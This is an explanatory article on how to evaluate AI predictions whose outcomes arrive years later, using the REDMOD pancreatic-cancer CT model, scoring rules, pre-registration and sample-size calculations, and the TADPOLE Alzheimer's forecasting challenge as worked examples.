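# Evaluating AI predictions whose outcomes are known only years later

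## Claims that can only be checked later, and how a forecast is scored

Some AI predictions are about facts that nobody can look up yet. A system might predict whether a patient with a normal-looking scan will have cancer in two years, whether a drug entering trials will fail, or whether a research idea will matter. To evaluate such a system, evaluators have to record its predictions, wait for the outcomes, and compare the two. Medical researchers have tested risk scores and screening tests this way for decades, and many of the methods come from medicine.

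REDMOD (Radiomics-based Early Detection Model) looks for pancreatic cancer in abdominal CT scans that radiologists have already read as normal. Sovanlal Mukherjee, Ajit Goenka and colleagues, most of them at the Mayo Clinic, published it in the journal *Gut* in April 2026. According to The ASCO Post's *AI Model Enables Earlier Detection of Pancreatic Cancer on Routine CT Scans*, software outlines the pancreas and computes 968 numerical features of the image. A statistical model then turns 40 of these into a risk score, and REDMOD flags the scan if the score is above a set threshold.

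The team used old scans whose outcomes were already known, so it did not have to wait for answers. It gathered scans of 219 patients who were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer 3 to 36 months later, and of 1,243 people who stayed free of it for at least three years. HealthDay's *AI Model IDs Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma at Prediagnostic Stage* (2026) reports that the team trained the model on 969 patients and tested it on 493, of whom 63 later had cancer and 430 did not.

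REDMOD flagged 73.0% of the 63 scans from people later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. Two specialist radiologists, reading the same scans blind, flagged 38.9% on average. The median gap between scan and diagnosis was 475 days. On scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the model flagged 68% and the radiologists 23%, though GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT* reports the researchers' caution that these cases were few. BMJ Group, which publishes *Gut*, counts 56 such scans across the training and test sets. Live Science's *New AI model spots pancreatic cancer up to 3 years earlier* reports that the radiologists correctly cleared 92.2% of healthy people, compared with 81.1% for the model.

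On the day of the scan, nobody could have known whether a flag was right. The radiologists who first read the scans had reported no mass to biopsy. A second opinion would not have settled the question either, since the two specialists who reread scans for the study missed most of the cancers and suspected cancer in some healthy people. The later diagnosis settled it. The 475 days are how far the archived scans preceded the diagnoses. Because no doctor acted on a flag, the study could not measure how much sooner a patient would have learned of the cancer.

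### Three kinds of claim

Some claims can be checked now, with enough money or effort. If a model reports a two-centimetre mass in the pancreas, a doctor can order an endoscopic ultrasound and take a tissue sample. If a model writes a program, somebody can run it. REDMOD's claims can be checked only later, because no test, however expensive, can settle them on the day of the scan. Other claims can never be checked, such as the claim that a particular patient who died would have lived if a surgeon had operated a year earlier.

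Some claims that now take years to check may become checkable sooner. Researchers are investigating whether REDMOD's signal marks the spot where the tumour later appears, according to Mayo Clinic's *AI identifies pancreatic cancer years before diagnosis, offering potential for earlier treatment* (2026). If it does, doctors would know where to take a sample, and one biopsy would be enough to check some of these claims. The wording of a claim also affects whether a later outcome settles it. A diagnosis in 2028 settles the claim that a patient would receive one within three years of a 2026 scan, but it only makes likely the stronger claim that the cancer was already there in 2026.

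Expert review of a prediction whose outcome is still unknown can catch obvious mistakes quickly, but it measures agreement with experts. In REDMOD's test, radiologists found 24 or 25 of the 63 cancers on average, and the model found 46. If a radiologist with that average score had graded the model's flags at the time, at least 21 correct flags would have been marked as errors because the radiologist saw nothing wrong on those scans. A model that merely copied the radiologist would have received full marks and added nothing. Grading this way therefore penalizes the predictions that make the model useful. Training a system on such grades makes this worse, because the system learns to produce what experts already believe or to argue well, and neither has any bearing on whether the cancer is there.

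### Index date, horizon and outcome

The index date is when a system makes its prediction, and the system may use only information available by then. For REDMOD, it is the day of the scan. The horizon is the time between the index date and the date for judging the outcome, about three years for REDMOD. The outcome, or label, is the later fact used to score the prediction. For REDMOD, it is a diagnosis of pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma, the most common form of pancreatic cancer.

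The same model can get a different score at a different horizon. Goenka told Live Science that the cancer process starts 10 to 15 years before the disease shows. If so, some of REDMOD's flags that count as wrong at three years may count as correct at six.

### What a flag is worth

Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom a test flags, which for REDMOD is 46 of 63. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the test does not flag, here about 349 of 430. Both figures give the probability of a test result given the outcome, but a flagged patient needs to know the probability of cancer given the flag.

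In the test set REDMOD flagged the 46 and about 81 others, so 46 of 127 flagged patients had cancer, or 36%. But that depends on the mix of patients, and the researchers had assembled a set in which 13% later had cancer. For any other mix the calculation is:

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here means the share of people who will have the outcome within the horizon. If the prevalence of pancreatic cancer is 1 in 1,000, 100 people in a group of 100,000 will have it. REDMOD would flag 73 of those 100, along with 18.9% of the other 99,900, which is 18,881 people. Only 73 of the 18,954 flags would be right, about 1 in 260.

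One in 1,000 is close to the general population's three-year risk, which the meta-analysis *Accuracy of the END-PAC Model* puts at about 0.11%. REDMOD's developers have in mind a narrower group, people with new-onset diabetes, which can be an early sign of the cancer. *Risk of Pancreatic Cancer in Glycemically Defined New-Onset Diabetes* (Alexander, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) followed 18,838 such adults over 50 and estimated a three-year incidence of 0.62%. The ENDPAC score, which combines age with changes in weight and blood glucose, can narrow the group further. In the four studies listed in *Determining the feasibility of calculating pancreatic cancer risk scores*, patients scoring 3 or more had three-year risks between 2.0% and 3.6%. The table applies REDMOD's test-set sensitivity and specificity to each group.

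| Group | Three-year risk | Correct flags per 10,000 scans | False alarms per 10,000 scans | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REDMOD's test set | 12.8% | 933 | 1,648 | 36% |
| New-onset diabetes, ENDPAC 3 or more | 3% | 219 | 1,833 | 11% |
| New-onset diabetes, over 50 | 0.62% | 45 | 1,878 | 2.4% |
| General population | 0.1% | 7 | 1,888 | 0.4% |

The number of cancers to find shrinks from row to row, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. Let's Win Pancreatic Cancer's *Could AI Help Detect the Pancreatic Cancers We Usually Miss?* (2026) reports that a flag, together with other factors, might raise a patient's estimated three-year risk from 3% to between 12% and 15%. The test-set figures alone give just under 11%. Getting to 15% requires a specificity of about 87.5%, which REDMOD reached on an outside dataset of 80 people.

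The radiologists do better on the same calculation than in the headline comparison. At a cancer risk of 3%, about 13% of their flags would be correct, a slightly higher share than the model's. They flag fewer people and miss more cancers. Whether that is better depends on how the harm of a missed cancer compares with the harm of a needless work-up, and nobody has yet defined what work-up should follow a REDMOD flag. To compare them more directly, one could raise the model's threshold until it also cleared 92% of healthy people, then count how many cancers it still caught.

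These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, which they may not. The pancreas of a patient with diabetes and weight loss could look abnormal for reasons other than cancer. Goenka told GI & Hepatology News that performance at true deployment prevalence "has not yet been tested", and *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (Khan, Belhaj and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about REDMOD and two earlier imaging models. It also cites a meta-analysis of models that predict pancreatic cancer from health records. Those models ranked patients fairly well, but at population prevalence fewer than 1 in 100 of their flags were correct.

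AI-PACED, a prospective trial whose official title includes the words "feasibility study", has now begun. It enrols people aged 50 and over with new-onset diabetes and an ENDPAC score of at least 3. The National Cancer Institute lists it as active at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. Participants choose one of three groups: repeated CT scans with blood samples over a year, blood samples alone, or no procedures. Researchers then check everyone's medical records for a diagnosis for up to 36 months. The registry entry, as reproduced in Tundra Space's *A Screening Program to Improve the Early Detection of Sporadic Pancreatic Cancer*, gives a start date of 24 March 2026, an end date of March 2029 and an enrolment of 100. At a risk of 2.0% to 3.6%, we should expect two to four cancers among 100 people, not all of whom will have scans. The trial can therefore show whether patients return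 for repeat scans and roughly how often false alarms occur, but it will provide little evidence about sensitivity.

### Ranking patients: the AUC

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the model catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scoring averages 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. REDMOD's AUC was 0.82. The test set contains 63 × 430 = 27,090 pairs of one patient who developed cancer and one who did not, and the model gave the patient with cancer the higher score in about 22,200 of them.

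The ASCO Post gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.81 to 0.83 for that figure, which is surprisingly narrow. A standard formula for 63 cases and 430 controls gives roughly 0.75 to 0.89, so the published interval probably leaves out how much the figure would vary with a different set of 63 cases.

The AUC measures discrimination, meaning how well predictions rank cases that have the outcome above those that do not. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every score does not change it.

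### Stating probabilities: calibration and the Brier score

A doctor deciding whether to order an invasive test needs to know a patient's risk as well as how it ranks against other patients' risks. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk should have the outcome. The claim that a flag raises the risk to 12–15% is about calibration, and could be tested by following a few thousand flagged people for three years. Khan and colleagues found that studies of AI in pancreatic cancer almost always report an AUC but rarely report calibration.

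A common cause of poor calibration is training a model on data with a higher share of cases than the population it will be used on. Of REDMOD's 969 training patients, 156 (16%) later had cancer. Unless its developers correct for this, a model trained on such data will give about a 16% chance of cancer to a patient whose scan has no evidence either way. In the group that AI-PACED enrols, that patient's chance is closer to 3%.

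The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that two of ten patients later have cancer, and that three forecasters gave these probabilities:

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 20% for all ten | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 90% for four patients, including both cancers; 10% for the other six | 0.875 | 0.17 |
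| Corrected | 50% for the same four; 0% for the other six | 0.875 | 0.10 |

The flat forecaster is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell one patient from another. Its score is (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) ÷ 10 = 0.16. The overconfident forecaster has found the right four people to worry about, but only half of those at "90%" have cancer, and the two misses at 0.81 each wipe out the advantage. Its score is (2 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 6 × 0.1²) ÷ 10 = 0.17. The corrected forecaster ranks the patients identically and states honest numbers. (With only ten patients this could all be luck, so imagine the pattern repeating over thousands.)

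A forecaster who wants a low Brier score does best by stating the probability it actually holds. Say it believes the chance of cancer is *q* and states *p*. By its own lights, it should expect a score of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The last term does not depend on the stated probability *p*. The squared term is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise, so stating a probability above or below *q* worsens the expected score. If *q* is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating zero gives 0.30.

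Other scores that look just as natural lack this property. If the penalty is the distance between *p* and the outcome, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.42 for stating an honest 30% and 0.30 for stating zero, so stating zero is the better strategy for every risk below one half. Counting correct yes-or-no answers has the same flaw. In REDMOD's test set, a rule that answers "no" for every patient is right for 430 of 493 patients, or 87%, while REDMOD is right for about 80%.

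When an outcome is rare, Brier scores tend to be close together. If 1 person in 1,000 will have the cancer, a forecaster who says 0.1% for everyone scores 0.000999, and one who says zero for everyone scores 0.001. Both scores look very good, even though neither forecaster has identified a single patient. An AI's Brier score therefore means little without the score of a comparator, the simpler or existing method that the AI has to beat, on the same patients.

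## Fixing the claim, the outcome, the sample size and the pass mark in advance

Suppose a company says its AI has identified a class of cancer drugs that will fail in late trials. Nobody could score this claim, because it leaves open which drugs belong to the class, what counts as failing and by when. It also sets no pass mark, so if seven of eight drugs failed, the company could call that a success even if most cancer drugs fail at that stage anyway. Evaluators have to settle these points before the outcomes arrive, because afterwards everyone can see which choice favours whom.

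A claim about one drug class also amounts to little more than a single prediction, because drugs in a class act on the same target and tend to fail together if the theory about that target is wrong. A more useful and testable claim is that the system can predict which trials, across many classes, will fail.

### From a vague claim to a protocol

The table gives one way to write the test. The dates and categories are only illustrative.

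| Element | What the protocol fixes |
|---|---|
| Population | Every phase 3 trial of a cancer drug that sponsors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, in the three years before the index date and that has not yet ended or reported results |
| Index date | 1 March 2027 for all trials |
| Horizon | Six years, to 1 March 2033 |
| Prediction | The probability, from 0 to 100%, that the trial fails |
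| Outcome | Success if the trial meets the primary endpoint listed on the index date; failure if it ends in any other way |
| Data source | Registry results first, then a journal article, then the sponsor's announcement |
| Void cases | Duplicate entries, and trials that never enrol a patient |
| Comparator | The failure rate of earlier trials with the same cancer type and kind of sponsor |
| Pass mark | A lower mean Brier score than the comparator's, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero |

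Medical reviewers use a similar list called PICOTS (population, index model, comparator model, outcome, timing, setting). *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) recommends it as the first step in judging a prediction model. PICOTS has no entry for void cases or a pass mark, so evaluators have to add those.

Defining the outcome takes the most care. According to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, existing models of trial "success" predict anything from early termination to approval. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tests language models by having them estimate the probability that a phase 3 cancer trial will be completed rather than terminated or withdrawn. A completed trial can still show that the drug does not work, so a good score on that question would not support the company's claim. The definition in the table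 counts a trial that stops for lack of money as a failure, so a system could earn credit for spotting sponsors in financial trouble. An evaluator who cares only about the biology could treat those trials as void, but would then have to decide which sponsors' stated reasons for stopping to believe.

The population has to include failures as well as successes. *Forecasting novel therapeutic development in biomedical research* describes a signal meant to identify drugs that will succeed. The signal appeared early for 81 of the 99 successful drugs in the main sample (82%), but also for 13 of 21 promising drugs that later failed (62%). A test on the successes alone would not have shown how often the signal also appeared for failures. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence applications in clinical trial risk assessment* covers 142 studies and lists selection bias, poor evaluation and a lack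 of prospective studies among the obstacles to using such systems. At least one live test now exists, *CT Open* (2026), an open platform for predicting trial outcomes.

MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that scores from different sets of events can't be compared fairly, so the comparator has to predict the same trials. A statistical base rate is the easiest comparator to produce, but human forecasts can also be used. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), a study of forecasting tournaments, subtracted the Brier score of the crowd's median forecast from each forecaster's own.

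### Who decides the outcomes

Even a careful definition leaves disputed cases. A trial may have two primary endpoints and meet one, or a sponsor may change the endpoint halfway through. Whoever decides these cases may lean towards calling a trial a failure if they have seen that the AI gave it an 80% chance of failing.

A small bias in ruling on outcomes is enough to spoil the test. Suppose the AI gives a trial an 80% chance of failure and the comparator gives it 60%. If the trial fails, the AI's Brier score is better by 0.12, and if it succeeds, the AI's score is worse by 0.28. The ruling therefore changes the difference between their scores by 0.40. Wrong rulings in the AI's favour on 1 such claim in 40 would produce an average improvement of 0.01, the size of effect that many tests are designed to detect.

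The people who resolve outcomes should see the registry pages and publications but never the predictions, and none of them should work for the company. Two people can rule on each claim separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Decisions to void a case should follow the same rules, because a company that knows its predictions can find reasons to void the ones it got wrong.

An independent panel may still be able to tell what the model predicted. In the plan described in *AI-driven early detection of severe influenza in Jiangsu, China*, an independent panel confirms which patients had severe influenza, but clinicians at 87 hospitals receive the model's risk scores within two hours of entering a case. Their notes could reflect those scores, so someone would have to remove any trace of the scores before the panel reads the notes. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic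 Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends a silent test first, in which the model makes predictions during normal care but clinicians do not see them.

### What automated resolution gets wrong

Language models can now write and resolve questions in bulk. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated 14,073 draft questions from news articles and company forecasts, then used other AI agents to discard ambiguous, trivial or duplicate ones. That left 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, such as whether a regulator would approve a particular drug by 31 December. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved them. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further ruling on the 131 questions where the three disagreed.

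An expert then resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand and found that 3 should have been void. After a small statistical adjustment, the researchers estimate that 3.9% of all their questions were void, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions. The 95% interval is 1.1% to 8.4%, so the automated questions may be void as often as the human-written ones, but they are unlikely to be void much more often.

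The resolver was worse at recognizing void questions than the question writer was at avoiding them. It voided only 5 of the 1,499 questions, although a 3.9% void rate implies that about 58 were void. Its four errors in the hand-checked sample were two wrong answers and two answers to void questions. The researchers estimated its error rate at 4.9%, with an interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

Some of the causes matter for long-range tests. The Gemini agents tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the source was allowed for that question. Current agents also have trouble with search forms, pages that load only after a click, and long PDFs. They do badly when answering "no" requires proof that something obscure did not happen. For example, one question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because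 a lack of search results did not show that the Treasury had added nobody. Drug trials raise the same problem, since a sponsor that abandons a trial may publish nothing.

Using one model as both forecaster and resolver is also risky. Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score in the study, 0.134 against 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5, but Gemini agents had decided most of the outcomes. If 2% of the rulings were wrong, and all of those favoured Gemini on questions where the two models' forecasts were 20 percentage points apart, the errors would account for 0.008 of the 0.015 gap. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but using a different model to resolve the questions would rule it out.

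Resolving a question by hand took 13 minutes on average. At that rate, 1,800 claims would take about 390 hours, a modest amount of work after a six-year wait. Automated agents could resolve the claims first, and people could then check every disputed case and a random sample of the rest.

### Freezing the test

Pre-registration means depositing a dated protocol in a public registry before anyone can know the results. The protocol should specify the main score and how to calculate it. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* used two pre-registered measures of accuracy, one for single forecasts and one for a forecaster's average over a season. Some analyses of the season average included only people who had forecast on at least ten questions. A team that could choose such a cut-off after seeing the results could try several and report the most flattering one.

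The predictions need a date as well. If the company does not want to publish them, it can publish a hash, a short string of characters that a standard function computes from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash, so when the company releases the file years later, anyone can recompute the hash and check that nothing has changed. All the predictions should go into one file with a long random key, which stops outsiders from working out a prediction between 0 and 100 by hashing all 101 possibilities.

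A company could commit to twenty sets of predictions and reveal only the best, because a hash does not show that the file was the only one. If none of the twenty had any skill and each had an independent 2.5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one would pass would be 40%. The registry entry therefore has to list every system the company is entering and every trial it must predict. The protocol should also state in advance the penalty for a missing prediction, such as the comparator's probability or a fixed poor score.

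Everyone should submit all their predictions before the first outcome is known. MacKay's mathematics department at the University of York ran a World Cup tournament in which people gave probabilities for each match, round by round. With a few games to go, MacKay was leading and switched to more cautious probabilities to protect the lead. People who are behind have the opposite incentive, to gamble on extreme probabilities. A pass mark creates the same temptation as a prize, because a narrow miss counts the same as a wide one. Submitting early stops forecasters from reacting to their scores, but a weak forecaster could still gamble from the start, so evaluators should publish the margin along with the verdict.

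The protocol also has to fix the model version, the prompt and the settings. The prompt in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* lists the same fields for each trial, cuts off the eligibility criteria at 6,000 characters, and requires one line with a whole number from 0 to 100. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the protocol should specify how many times to run the prompt and how to combine the answers. That choice affects the result because the Brier score of an averaged forecast is at least as good as the average of the separate forecasts' Brier scores.

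Finally, evaluators should save a copy of everything the model could read on the index date. Bosse and colleagues stored the results of their web research separately from the forecasts, so they could later give the same material to Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released afterwards. Using a saved copy also keeps out later changes to registry entries, which can hint at the outcome as a trial proceeds. With a six-year horizon, the company will probably have replaced the model long before the results arrive. The test then measures the old version, but evaluators can at least run the new version on the stored inputs and see how far its predictions differ.

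### What the medical guidelines require

Two guidelines for medical prediction models cover much of this. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report. PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging how far to trust a study, with 18 questions about the evaluation of a model. The reviewer makes an overall judgement, so one bad answer does not automatically mean the study is untrustworthy.

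| Subject | TRIPOD+AI: what to report | PROBAST+AI: what to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and horizon | The definition, the horizon, and how and when researchers assessed the outcome | Whether the definition and the time interval were appropriate |
| Blinding | Any steps to blind the assessment | Whether assessors worked without knowledge of the predictor data |
| Inputs | What they were and when researchers measured them | Whether they would be available when the model is used |
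| Sample size | How researchers chose it and why it is sufficient | Whether it was reasonable |
| Follow-up | Numbers with and without the outcome, and a summary of follow-up time | Whether the analysis dealt properly with missing or censored data |
| Calculation of predictions | The formula, code or programming interface | No question |
| Protocol and registration | Where to find them, or a statement that there are none | No question |

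A study can do well on both TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI without having fixed anything in advance. Researchers can satisfy TRIPOD+AI by stating that they had no protocol, and none of the 18 questions in PROBAST+AI is about registration. The calculation item is also weak for commercial language models, because a company can change the model behind an API without changing the API itself. A buyer who wants a test fixed in advance will have to ask separately for the registration, the hashes and the model version.

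### How many outcomes a test needs

In a test of a single model, the number of people who have the outcome usually matters more than the total number of people. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset to see how sample size affected the accuracy of the performance estimates. They concluded that a test needs at least 100 people with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more.

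If 2% of people have the outcome within five years, a study needs to follow 100 ÷ 0.02 = 5,000 people for five years to observe 100 events, or 10,000 people to observe 200. About 0.62% of people over 50 with new-onset diabetes develop pancreatic cancer within three years, so observing 100 cases in this group requires about 16,000 people. REDMOD's test set had 63 cases. Even with 100 cases, a sensitivity of 73% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 64% to 82%.

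Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as only a starting point. They simulated 100 small studies of a covid-19 model, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, and made the model perfectly calibrated in the simulation. Among patients with a predicted risk of 5% or less, the observed risk still ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies. They recommend choosing how narrow the confidence intervals should be, then calculating the required sample size from the expected event rate, AUC and spread of predictions, and they provide software for this.

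Comparing two forecasters takes a different calculation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing language models on the same questions. In its simplest form, it is:

number of claims = (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ difference²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The SD is the standard deviation, across claims, of the difference between the two forecasters' Brier scores. With an SD of 0.15 and a mean difference of 0.01, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0225 ÷ 0.0001 = 1,764, or about 1,800 independent claims.

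A forecaster who is always 10 percentage points away from the true probability has a Brier score that is, on average, 0.01 worse than that of a forecaster who always gives the true probability. MacKay calculates that the first forecaster still has about a 16% chance of beating the second by luck over 100 questions whose true probability is 50%. MacKay won the department's 64-match tournament in 2010 by 0.002 and concludes that this was probably luck.

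The SD of 0.15 is an assumption, but evaluators can check it before any outcome is known. For a given set of claims, the variation due to chance outcomes cannot exceed the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two forecasters' probabilities, so 0.15 is a safe figure if the AI and the comparator typically differ by 15 points. Bosse and colleagues' results imply a similar SD of about 0.13. They found that breaking questions into subquestions improved Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.141 to 0.132 on 500 questions, and the new method scored better in 94.4% of random resamples of the data. They call the improvement significant, but a two-sided 5% test would require the new method to score better in about 97.5% of resamples. With 500 questions and an SD of 0.13, a test has 80% power only for differences of 0.016 or more.

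The pass mark also affects the sample size. The drug protocol's pass mark requires only that the AI beat the comparator. A buyer who needs an improvement of at least 0.01 should require the whole confidence interval to lie above 0.01, and 1,800 claims would then give 80% power only if the true improvement were 0.02. The target improvement has to be smaller for rare outcomes, where Brier scores lie close together. At a 2% risk, an improvement of 0.01 would mean roughly halving the Brier score of a forecaster who says 2% for everyone.

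### When claims rise and fall together

The figure of 1,800 assumes that the claims are independent. If trials come in groups of *m*, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number is approximately:

effective number = number of claims ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Suppose the 1,800 trials fall into groups of ten that share a drug target, with a correlation of 0.2. The divisor is 2.8, so the trials carry as much information as about 640 independent ones. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.017 or more, and detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 5,000 trials. If the correlation were 1, the 1,800 trials would count as 180.

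The effect can be large. Miller measured it on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and found that the correct standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. The test therefore gave about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions would have.

Claims that look different can also depend on the same event. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 121 questions concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza, and a single ceasefire could have decided many of them. A language model compared pairs of questions within each topic and rated 70% of the pairs completely different, but it compared their subjects, which is weak evidence about whether their answers would be correlated.

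Evaluators can allow for this by calculating standard errors over groups of claims. They have to name the groups in the protocol, because grouping trials by drug target, sponsor or cancer type can give different confidence intervals. Grouping cannot correct for a shock that hits every trial at once, such as a pandemic that halts enrolment, and a test with a single index date is especially vulnerable to such a shock. Spreading the index dates over several years would help, but it would lengthen the wait and require a separate set of locked predictions for each date.

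## Choosing a design: wait for the outcome, store the inputs, or replay the past

Two other designs are faster than the drug-trial test in the previous section, which takes six years. If someone kept scans, blood samples or documents from years ago, evaluators can run an AI on them today and compare its predictions with what has happened since. If nobody did, evaluators can try a backtest, in which they reconstruct what people knew on a past date and have the AI predict from there. With both designs, it is harder to show that the AI did not already have the answer.

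### Waiting: the TADPOLE challenge

TADPOLE (The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution) was an open contest to forecast what would happen to people at risk of Alzheimer's disease. It used data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running US study that scans and tests volunteers. Entrants received the histories of 896 people whom ADNI expected to examine again, and had to submit forecasts by 15 November 2017. Scoring used only visits after 1 January 2018, so no entrant could have seen the answers.

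Each entrant could make up to three entries under the rules in *TADPOLE Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2018). Nobody knew when each person being studied would next come in, so entrants made forecasts for every month of the next five years. They forecast the diagnosis (normal, mild cognitive impairment or probable Alzheimer's), the score on a cognitive test called ADAS-Cog13, and the volume of the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that grow as the brain shrinks.

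*The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge* (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2020) reports how 92 algorithms from 33 teams performed on the 219 people who had returned by April 2019. The table covers the entries that used people's full histories.

| Forecast | Best entry | Best simple benchmark | Best of 100 random forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (AUC, higher is better) | 0.931 | 0.846 | 0.800 |
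| Ventricle volume (average error, as % of the volume inside the skull) | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Cognitive score (average error in points) | 4.70 | 4.19 | 4.52 |

The AUC here is an average over the three pairs of diagnoses. The organizers made the random forecasts by adding noise to each person's last measurement. When dozens of entries compete, some will do well by luck, and the best of 100 random forecasts shows roughly how well an entry can score by luck alone.

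Entrants could predict diagnosis and ventricle volume better than the benchmarks, but not the cognitive score, ADAS-Cog13. An average error of 4.70 points is large, since drug trials often count a change of 4 points as a response to treatment. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the scores vary too much from one visit to the next, or that the follow-up was too short for much decline.

The 4.19 in the last row comes from a version of the benchmark that the organizers found during the evaluation. The version they had given to entrants, which also used a genetic marker, had an error of 4.75, about the same as the best entry's. It is therefore safer to conclude only that no entry clearly beat a simple model.

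A similar caveat applies to the averages of all the entries, which the organizers also added. The mean forecast had an error of 3.75 points on the cognitive score, lower than any single entry. On ventricle volume, the median forecast had the lowest error, 0.38, while the mean forecast's error was 0.48. Picking the mean for one measure and the median for the other after seeing the results will overstate how well averaging works.

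The AUC of 0.931 for diagnosis is also weaker evidence that the algorithms can predict decline than it appears. Only 18 of the 219 people had moved to a worse diagnosis since the previous phase of the study. On an accuracy measure that weights the three diagnoses equally, repeating everyone's last diagnosis scored 79% and the best entry scored 85%. The organizers wanted to help drug trials recruit people who were about to get worse, but 18 such people are far too few to show which algorithm can identify them.

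Most of the forecasts never received a score. Entrants had to make 896 × 60 = 53,760 monthly forecasts of each measure, but the evaluation used only 223 clinical visits, enough to score 0.4% of them. All of those visits fell in the first 16 months of the five-year forecast period. The organizers had expected data from about 330 people but got 219, and they planned to repeat the evaluation as more data came in. The news page of EuroPOND, the research consortium that ran the contest, ends in February 2021 and mentions no second formal evaluation. A long test therefore needs someone who has the money to score it at the end and is responsible for doing so.

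TADPOLE took two years from opening for entries to the results. It was cheap for its organizers because ADNI, which began with a budget of $60 million for five years, was already examining the volunteers. Without such a cohort, the follow-up would have been by far the largest cost.

Waiting ensured that the algorithms had not seen the outcomes, but it could not show whether they would work outside ADNI. In *Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) trained the winning algorithm, Frog, and four others on ADNI data and tested them on 2,312 people from studies in the United States, Australia and Singapore. They had to use a different cognitive test because some of the studies had not used ADAS-Cog13. The best model overall was a neural network that used Frog's method of summarizing a patient's history, and it remained the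 best for forecasts up to six years ahead. Another model, AD-Map, was among the best on cognition and ventricle volume but the worst on diagnosis. The researchers could test six-year forecasts without waiting six years because other people had already collected the data.

### Live tests of language models

Live tests of language models also wait for outcomes, but usually for much less time. ForecastBench includes only questions whose answers nobody knows when the models forecast. Some questions come from prediction markets. Others are about data series such as economic statistics, and for these the models give probabilities at eight horizons, from one week to ten years.

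The first round was in July 2024, so its three-year forecasts cannot be scored until July 2027. The scores on those data series so far therefore cover horizons of a year or less. Bosse and colleagues' automated questions had even shorter horizons, of weeks or months. Short horizons let evaluators test each new model soon after its release and collect hundreds of outcomes within a season. But these results give only indirect evidence about a claim with a six-year horizon, such as the one about drug trials.

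### Storing: the PRoBE design

Medical researchers face the same problem with blood tests for early cancer. If they measure a new marker in healthy volunteers today, they may wait ten years to learn who falls ill. In 2008 a group of biostatisticians and epidemiologists proposed a standard way around this, called PRoBE (prospective-specimen-collection, retrospective-blinded-evaluation). It works as follows:

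1. Researchers decide whom the test is for and enrol a cohort from that population.
2. They take samples from everyone in the same way and store them, before anyone knows who will fall ill.
3. They follow the whole cohort and establish everyone's outcome by the same procedure.
4. They draw cases (people who had the outcome) and controls (people who did not) at random from the cohort.
5. A laboratory measures the marker in those samples without knowing which are cases. If the test combines several markers, the researchers have already fixed the formula.
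6. The researchers match the results to the outcomes and compare them with a pass mark that they set in advance.

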